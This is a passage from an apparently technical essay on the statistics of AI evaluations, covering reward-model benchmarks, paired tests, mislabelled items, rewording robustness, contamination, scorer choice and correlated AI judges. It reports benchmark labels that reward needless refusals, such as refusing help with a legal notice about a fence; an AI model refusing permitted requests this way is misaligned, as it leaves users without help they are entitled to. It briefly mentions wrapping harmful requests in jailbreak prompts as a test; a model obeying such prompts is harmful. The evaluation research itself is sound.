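But the set contains only 441 prompts. If the intraclass correlation within prompts is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, and the comparisons provide as much information as 794 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √5 to 1.57 points, and z falls to about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

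The 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value could be quite different. The nine comparisons use only six scores, so comparisons that share an answer are correlated. Even if a reward model gave all six answers independent random scores, r would average 1/6. The real answers also share their content, which should raise r further. A strong preference for style lowers r. A reward model that scored answers only on style would pass all three easy comparisons and fail all three hard ones on every prompt, so its score would hardly vary between prompts and r would be slightly negative.

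### Comparing the two models prompt by prompt

A paired test avoids this guess. It also uses the fact that both reward models saw the same prompts, which the calculation above ignores. For each prompt, the evaluator computes

d = (comparisons A got right − comparisons B got right) / 9

and then

z = average of d / (standard deviation of d / √441).

The two hypothetical cases below show how much pairing can matter. In both, A makes 397 errors (90% accuracy) and B makes 475 (88%), and the intraclass correlation is about 0.5 for each model.

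| Case | Prompts | Errors by A on each | Errors by B on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 57 | 6 | 6 |
| | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| | 43 | 0 | 3 |
| | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| | 323 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly separate errors | 73 | 0 | 6 |
| | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| | 271 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the models fail on the same difficult prompts, so those failures cancel out in d. The paired z is 3.4, which is strong evidence that A is better. In the second case, the models fail on different prompts, and z is only 1.1. B could easily have scored higher on a different sample of prompts.

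Results have to be paired by prompt. Pairing the 3,969 single comparisons instead would give a z of 2.8 in the second case, because that test again treats nine related results as separate evidence.

Even the right test compares only two particular reward models, so finding out which training method is better requires several runs of each. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained the same reward model five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 points for the overall RM-Bench score and 1.2 points for the score on the hard comparisons.

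### Items that every model answers alike

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected results from 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Six were reward models, which produce a score, and 108 were generative models, which write out a judgement. All 108 generative models gave the same answer on 1,685 of the items.

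Their published counts show that 924 of these items test safety. That is 23% of all safety items, compared with under 5% of the rest. The share is 32% in the safety part of RewardBench but 3% in the safety part of RewardBench 2. These items can't distinguish between the generative models, although the six reward models may still differ on them.

RM-Bench supplies 10,324 of the 20,986 items, and these come from at most 1,327 prompts. Nearly half of the matrix therefore consists of style variants, which skews the estimated trait levels towards whatever RM-Bench measures.

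### Wrong labels that spread

The main purpose of the study was to find items whose label is wrong, meaning that the "chosen" answer is really the worse one. Truong and colleagues look for weak or negative correlations between items. Land and Bikel instead add a floor c and a ceiling d to the two-parameter model:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b)).

The ceiling, d, is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model. The method fits each item's curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flags the item if d = 0 fits better, which happens when stronger models reject the official answer more often than weaker ones do.

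The method flagged 874 items. A strong language model weighed the arguments on both sides and classified 81% of these items as having a wrong label or no single best answer. Excluding those that were a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. That model may share biases with the models it was judging, but Land and Bikel also read several hundred of the items themselves.

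Some errors had passed through several benchmarks. One calculus problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The original textbook gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres, but the multiple-choice version in the knowledge test MMLU-Pro marks 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench, a set for testing AI judges, reused the wrong key, so its "chosen" answer is also wrong.

The typical labelling error in safety items is to reward needless refusals. In one RewardBench item, a user asks for help with a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and the refusal is labelled as the better answer. In RM-Bench, the chosen answer to "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" should be helpful, but it is also a refusal. This error appears in more than one of the prompt's style pairings.

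If the label on an RM-Bench prompt is wrong, all nine comparisons built from it can be wrong. Nine mislabelled safety prompts would be enough to create the two-point gap between A and B if A always agreed with the wrong labels, B never did, and the two tied on every other prompt. The paired test would still give a z of 3.0, because it only measures whether a difference would recur on similar prompts and doesn't detect wrong labels.

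Style variants can also create errors that the original pair did not have. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench, but only 5% of the hard safety comparisons. In many of the flagged chat comparisons, the concise chosen answer was too short to be useful. In response to a request for a recipe, for example, the chosen answer summarizes the dish in one sentence, while the rejected one lists the ingredients and steps. Low scores on hard comparisons are therefore partly due to bad labels, at least in chat.

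### A reward model that agrees with the mistakes

A reward model that scores answers on their quality should often disagree with wrong labels. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. The Skywork model also leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking, with 84.1% against 82.1% for the runner-up.

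Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The model's developers trained it on an unusually large collection of public preference data, which may have accidentally included benchmark items or their sources. Alternatively, the developers, or the makers of the synthetic data they used, may have optimised specifically for these benchmarks. The training data is not public, so outsiders cannot check it for overlap. Land and Bikel also note that a model may simply share a benchmark's labelling habits, and they treat high agreement as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

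The effect could be large enough to change the ranking. About 10% of the RewardBench 2 items in the study were flagged. If the same agreement rates applied to all of them, the extra 40 points of agreement would add about 4 points of accuracy, twice the model's lead. That is probably an upper estimate, because the 78% refers to the more strongly flagged items.

### Changing the wording

If a high score reflects sound judgement, it should stay high after small changes to the text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They paraphrased the text, added typing errors, put quotation marks around it, and wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing.

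All ten leading reward models lost accuracy, and some did worse than random guessing under certain changes. Of the seven that produce a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's mathematics items, every chosen solution had its final answer in a box, and every rejected one had it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%. A reward model can pass hundreds of items by relying on a cue like this, which makes the items depend on each other even if their prompts have nothing in common.

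They also trained a reward model of their own and measured its losses in each part of RewardBench.

| Part | Original accuracy | Loss after paraphrasing | Loss after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Chat, hard | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

Paraphrasing lowered the reward models' performance most on safety items, perhaps because the training data contained no dedicated safety examples. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the original text.

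The safety figures also limit how closely an item and its paraphrase can agree. If accuracy falls from 84.6% to 72.8%, at least 11.8% of the results must have changed, and the correlation between the two versions can't exceed 0.70. An auditor who assumed r = 1 for these pairs would discard information. These figures come from only one reward model, but few others are available for safety items.

Wu and colleagues trained a second version with a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. This reduced the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing safety items to 3.9 points, but accuracy on the original safety items fell to 78.9%. Across all the altered safety items, the new version's accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the standard model's 75.3%.

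### Testing for lost confidence

A reward model can become much less sure of an answer before its preference flips. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measure this with the confidence

logistic(r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected)).

If a change in wording lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, the item still counts as a pass, but the reward model has lost most of its margin. For each item, they subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. With N items, they compute

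effect size e = average difference / standard deviation of the differences,

t = e × √N.

If the change had no systematic effect, the sign of each difference would be random, so they get a p-value by flipping the signs at random and comparing t with the values that result. A reward model fails only if the p-value is low and e exceeds a margin chosen in advance. They repeat this for ten kinds of change and correct for the added risk of false alarms from running many tests.

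The margin is needed because t grows with the number of items. An effect size of 0.1 gives t = 2.1 with 441 items and t = 6.3 with 3,969, so in a large set almost any change will look significant. Repeated items make this worse, so on a set like RM-Bench, an auditor should first average the differences within each prompt, or else flip the signs of all of a prompt's comparisons together.

### Does a higher score lead to a better language model?

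Developers use reward models to improve language models, so a reward model's evaluation score matters only if it predicts that improvement. Whether it predicts improvement depends on how they use the reward model.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models with 16 answers per prompt, and the quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. This is strong evidence, but the seven tests they used cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat, not safety.

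The link is much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. The language model averaged 54.1 on their tests before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
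| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different base model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three very poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identified the poor reward models, but among the nine in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points made no visible difference to the trained model's results. The three reward models with the highest scores gave worse results than any of those nine. Without the very poor models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the trained model's average is about −0.7. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with other benchmarks, including RM-Bench. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

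Liu and colleagues report a more hopeful result for RM-Bench. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the quality of the trained language models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they used only four reward models. Their p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, match twelve data points, presumably the four reward models on three kinds of task. The three points from each reward model would not be independent, so the twelve would provide less evidence than twelve independent points. Even with twelve independent points, chance could easily explain the difference between the two correlations.

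The comparison included two safety tests of the trained language models. One was XSTest, which is also a source of RM-Bench's safety prompts, and this overlap may have raised the correlation. A developer choosing between reward models that score 90% and 88% would learn more by briefly training a language model with each, then testing the results for safety on prompts that appear in neither the reward-model benchmark nor the training data.

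## Comparing language models on sets with repeated items

Repeated items can change which of two language models scores higher. Suppose a set of 100 harmful requests contains 60 rewordings of one request and 40 distinct others. Model A can score higher on the full set by refusing more of the rewordings, even if model B refuses more of the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings refused | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
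| Distinct requests refused | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Average over the 100 items | 88% | 84% |
| Average over the 41 requests | 70.7% | 89.8% |

In the last row, the rewordings count as one request, on which A scores 1 and B scores 0.8. That gives (1 + 28)/41 for A and (0.8 + 36)/41 for B.

### When each average is right

Model A is 20 points better on the repeated request and 20 points worse on the others, so it leads only if the repeated request gets more than half of the total weight. That request gets 60% of the weight in the item average and 2.4% in the group average.

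The item average is the right measure if the 60% reflects real use. For example, A is the safer choice for a company whose logs show that 60% of harmful requests to its assistant ask for the same phishing email, in wordings much like those in the set.

If the 60 rewordings exist only because a developer filled in a template, the group average is easier to defend. Sometimes neither average is right. If the phishing request makes up 20% of the harmful requests in the logs, weighting it by that share gives scores of 76% for A and 88% for B.

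Logs of ordinary use provide little information about determined attackers. B complies with 12 of the 60 wordings, so someone who tries five of them at random has about a 69% chance of getting the email. But even if B scored zero on this request, it would still lead by 88% to 71% when each request counts once.

The same thing happens when evaluators average whole benchmarks. In one test, random weights changed the leader of a public ranking 38% of the time (Sha and Zhao). Sha and Zhao also prove that if two scores have a correlation of ρ across models, no weighted average can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Harmful-request and over-refusal benchmarks have a ρ of about −0.7, so the limit for them is 0.39, which is another reason to report the two separately.

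### Near-duplicates in the training data

Repeated items also magnify the effect of a leak, so a single leaked request could account for A's whole lead over B. Suppose A used to refuse 80% of the phishing rewordings, like B, and then its developer accidentally trained it on a close copy of that request. If A now refuses all 60, its item average has risen by 12 points but its group average by only half a point.

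Developers usually try to remove copies of test items from their training data, but their filters look mainly for shared strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found duplicates of every problem in the programming test MBPP and of 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

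One study split MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, into two halves of 125 problems. It trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained fresh copies of the same models with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates of the first half. Each problem in that half had four duplicates, matching the study's estimate of the rate in real training data. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the first half. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the second half, although the training data contained no duplicates of those problems. Deleting the leaked items from the test would therefore not remove the advantage.

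Scores on a related test of detective stories mostly stayed flat, which suggests that the models had learned the benchmark's kind of problem more than reasoning in general. This part of the evidence is weaker because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories, so it had little room to show a loss or a small gain, and one of the other models improved modestly. Part of Olmo 3's gap on the second half also came from the clean version getting worse during training.

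The effect varies between benchmarks. In a separate experiment, semantic duplicates of logic puzzles barely raised scores and sometimes lowered them. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, so that gain extended beyond MBPP.

*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found a similar effect in models that process images. Training on paraphrased test questions raised scores on the originals, even though the paraphrases were chosen to share as few word sequences as possible with them. The paper detects contamination by comparing a model's scores on the original questions and on altered versions. An uncontaminated model scored 44% on the originals and 52% on the altered versions, while a model trained on the originals scored 70% on the originals and 33% on the altered versions.

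Overlap alone doesn't prove that a score is too high. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examined models that score image captions, which do much the same job as reward models. The training files of one, EXPERT, contain half of the 26,122 samples in a test set on which its developers report results. The study does not claim that EXPERT's scores are inflated, because its retraining experiments on other models found inflation in Pearl but not in DENEB. Those experiments included a control that removed an equal amount of training data but kept the test duplicates. Without this control, a lower score after removing duplicates could have come from having less training data.

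None of these experiments used a safety evaluation set. The closest evidence is in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which reports that WildChat, a collection of real conversations used for training, shares eight-word sequences with prompts in safety evaluations. This shows that the texts overlap, but not how the overlap affects scores.

The effect might be different for safety. Training a model to refuse close copies of HarmBench requests could teach it to recognise HarmBench's style, which would raise its score without making it safer elsewhere. The training could also make the model more cautious about everything, which would raise its scores on other sets of harmful requests and lower them on OR-Bench-Hard. A developer could find out by training on paraphrases of half of HarmBench, then testing on the other half, on SORRY-Bench and on OR-Bench-Hard. Until someone does,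 a lead on a public set of harmful requests is more convincing if it also appears on newly written requests.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Removing repeated prompts doesn't change the scoring rule, which can matter more than the prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effects of the two using five benchmarks of harmful requests whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They scored the answers to each prompt set with all five scorers. Each of the 13 models answered each prompt once, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from differences in the answers.

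The table shows the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer without a refusal | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A clear violation of policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

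Across the whole experiment, the median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompt set changed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because the panel is small (p = 0.05).

The scorers affected some models more than others, which changed the ranking, although the models at the extremes mostly held their places. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models edited to suppress refusals stayed among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable: one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the prompts and scorer. People most need a benchmark to compare these middling models, since the difference between Gemma-2 and a model with its refusals removed is obvious without one.

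They then checked whether different benchmarks rank models similarly on the same harm. For each harm category, they compared two average rank correlations. The first is between different benchmarks' results on that harm, and the second is between results on that harm and on other harms within the same benchmark. If the benchmarks measure the harm itself, the first should be higher.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
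|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first correlation is higher in only four of the ten categories (before rounding), and by at most 0.03. With 13 models, differences that small mean nothing, so "four of ten" is less precise than it sounds. The large gaps are in the last three rows. A model's rank on privacy depends heavily on whose privacy prompts and scorer the evaluator picks.

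Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. Many were borderline, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise a response only if it gives instructions that someone could follow.

### Errors that items share through a scorer

One scorer usually marks every item in a benchmark, so a flaw in the scorer can cause the same error on many unrelated items. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests, and a third of those answers open with a warning that leads the scorer to pass them. The model scores 86.7% instead of 80%. Increasing the number of unrelated requests from 400 to 10,000 reduces the margin of error from about ±3.3 points to ±0.7, but the scoring error stays at 6.7 points. If a second model has the same true failure rate but never adds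 warnings, a paired test on a large set will show a highly significant difference between the two. Deduplicating the text won't help, because the requests are different.

In an extreme example from cybersecurity, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* that one benchmark's software cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so the software recorded empty answers. Correcting this and removing the reasoning before marking raised the model's score by 85.9 points. The benchmark has 30,000 questions, and adding more would not have exposed the fault.

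Different scoring can also make similar items look unrelated. Berriche and colleagues found two pairs of nearly equivalent tasks that ranked ten models quite differently (rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24), mainly because one benchmark gave partial credit, or accepted alternative names for the same thing, and the other did not.

Desai and colleagues looked for this effect across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They tested whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly when they share a concept or when they share a format. The formats were multiple choice, open answers matched to a key, and open answers marked by a language model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer helped to predict similarity. The benchmarks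 marked by a language model all use open answers, so some of their similarity may come from the kind of answer and not from the judge.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models on identical items in two formats. The models resisted agreeing with the user's opinion 34% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53% in open form. The top-scoring model also changed, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form to Claude Opus 4.6 in open form. Here too the scorer changed along with the format, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. *SafetyRepro* reports that such choices can reverse the order of two models on five alignment benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and XSTest.

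Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and checked their answers against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for the effective size of a group gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge.

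*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar figures for PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of paired answers compared for safety, where ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 2.9 independent ones. Neither model family nor prompt style fully explained the judges' shared errors, so a more varied panel may not remove them. Evaluators need human labels for a sample of answers from each model being compared, because a judge that is right 95% of the time overall may still make most of its errors on answers in one model's style.

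### Why do HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which is surprising if scorers matter this much. HarmBench scores responses with a general language model, while SORRY-Bench uses one fine-tuned for the task.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the 0.89 correlation is for whole benchmarks, while the low correlations in the table above are for single harms. For the six most concrete harms, the correlations between benchmarks were 0.78 to 0.85, although each used only some of the prompts. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, which includes 0.89. The correlations for privacy, political campaigning and hate are too low for chance to explain their difference from 0.89. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may also disagree about such harms, and this could be missed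 when comparing only whole-benchmark scores.

The choice of models may also contribute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 134 chat models with between one billion and about a trillion parameters, and correlations are higher when a panel includes both very lax and very strict models. But the smaller panel also had a wide range, since it included three models edited to suppress refusals, so range alone is a poor explanation.

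The choice of models can also change how benchmarks appear to relate. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined two safety benchmarks for AI agents, R-Judge and AgentHarm, that seemed to rank models in opposite orders in a small panel, but the pattern disappeared in a panel of 18 models. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between two reasoning benchmarks among 188 selected models, and about +0.50 among all 4,576.

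The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scorers may be more alike than the five that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared. AdvBench fits this explanation, since it grouped with the other phrase-matching benchmark and not with HarmBench, but its prompts are different too. A direct test would take little work, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released the models' answers. Someone could score the HarmBench answers with SORRY-Bench's judge and the SORRY-Bench answers with HarmBench's scorer, then compare the correlations separately for each harm.

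### Does a ranking carry over to other benchmarks?

Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, agreeing with the user, and the balance between refusing and answering. The study summarises how well a model's average predicts its standing in general with a generalisability coefficient, G. In its simplest form, with k benchmarks,

G = V / (V + U/k),

where V is the variance of the models' general levels and U is the variance of the strengths and weaknesses that each model shows on particular benchmarks. G is 1 if every benchmark separates the models identically, and 0 if the models have no consistent differences.

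The estimate of G from four benchmarks was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. If this estimate were accurate, U would be about 12 times as large as V, and an evaluator would need nearly 50 benchmarks of this kind to reach a G of 0.8. But the interval is so wide that the average could be anywhere from useless to quite reliable. On an earlier page about the study, Gringras gave G as 0.000 and concluded that rankings reverse completely across benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* still cites that near-zero result, which the revised interval doesn't support.

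A low G would not contradict the agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Those two benchmarks test nearly the same behaviour, while Gringras chose four different behaviours. A model can readily refuse harmful requests and still flatter its users, so agreement between two refusal benchmarks is no reason to expect the same ranking of models on bias or truthfulness.

More prompts per benchmark would not have narrowed the interval much, because its precision was limited by having only six models and four benchmarks. When comparing different setups, Gringras did account for repetition by using a bootstrap over prompts. Each prompt could appear up to 24 times in the data, once for each combination of the six models and four ways of running them.

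### What to report

A published comparison should include enough information for readers to tell whether repetition or scoring determines the result. The table shows such a report for models A and B. We assume that B refuses every distinct request that A refuses, plus eight more, and that the intraclass correlation is 0.5.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | 100 |
| Groups, and how the evaluator found them | 41 (one of 60 items and 40 single items), from the template record |
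| Effective sample size | About 5 for the item average, 41 for the group average |
| Item average | A 88%, B 84% |
| Paired difference and 95% interval | A ahead by 4 points (from 16 behind to 24 ahead) |
| Group average | A 71%, B 90% |
| Paired difference and 95% interval | B ahead by 19 points (from 7 to 31 ahead) |
| Scorer | Judge model and version, instructions, threshold, and agreement with human labels for each model |

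The first interval is rough because it depends mostly on a single group, but A's 4-point lead is clearly weak evidence, even for an evaluator who wants the item average. The evidence for B's lead is much stronger, but it would be weaker if the models failed on different requests. Readers can't tell this from the two scores, so the evaluator has to publish the paired interval or the individual results.

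*FUSE* already gives the first three entries for its harm queries. For the scorer, Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend also publishing the rubric, any example judgements in the judge's instructions, the settings, and whether the result holds with a different scorer. Evaluators can check this last item without collecting new answers from the models. If A and B swap ranks when a second judge scores the same answers, the evaluator should publish both results and have people read the answers on which the judges disagree.
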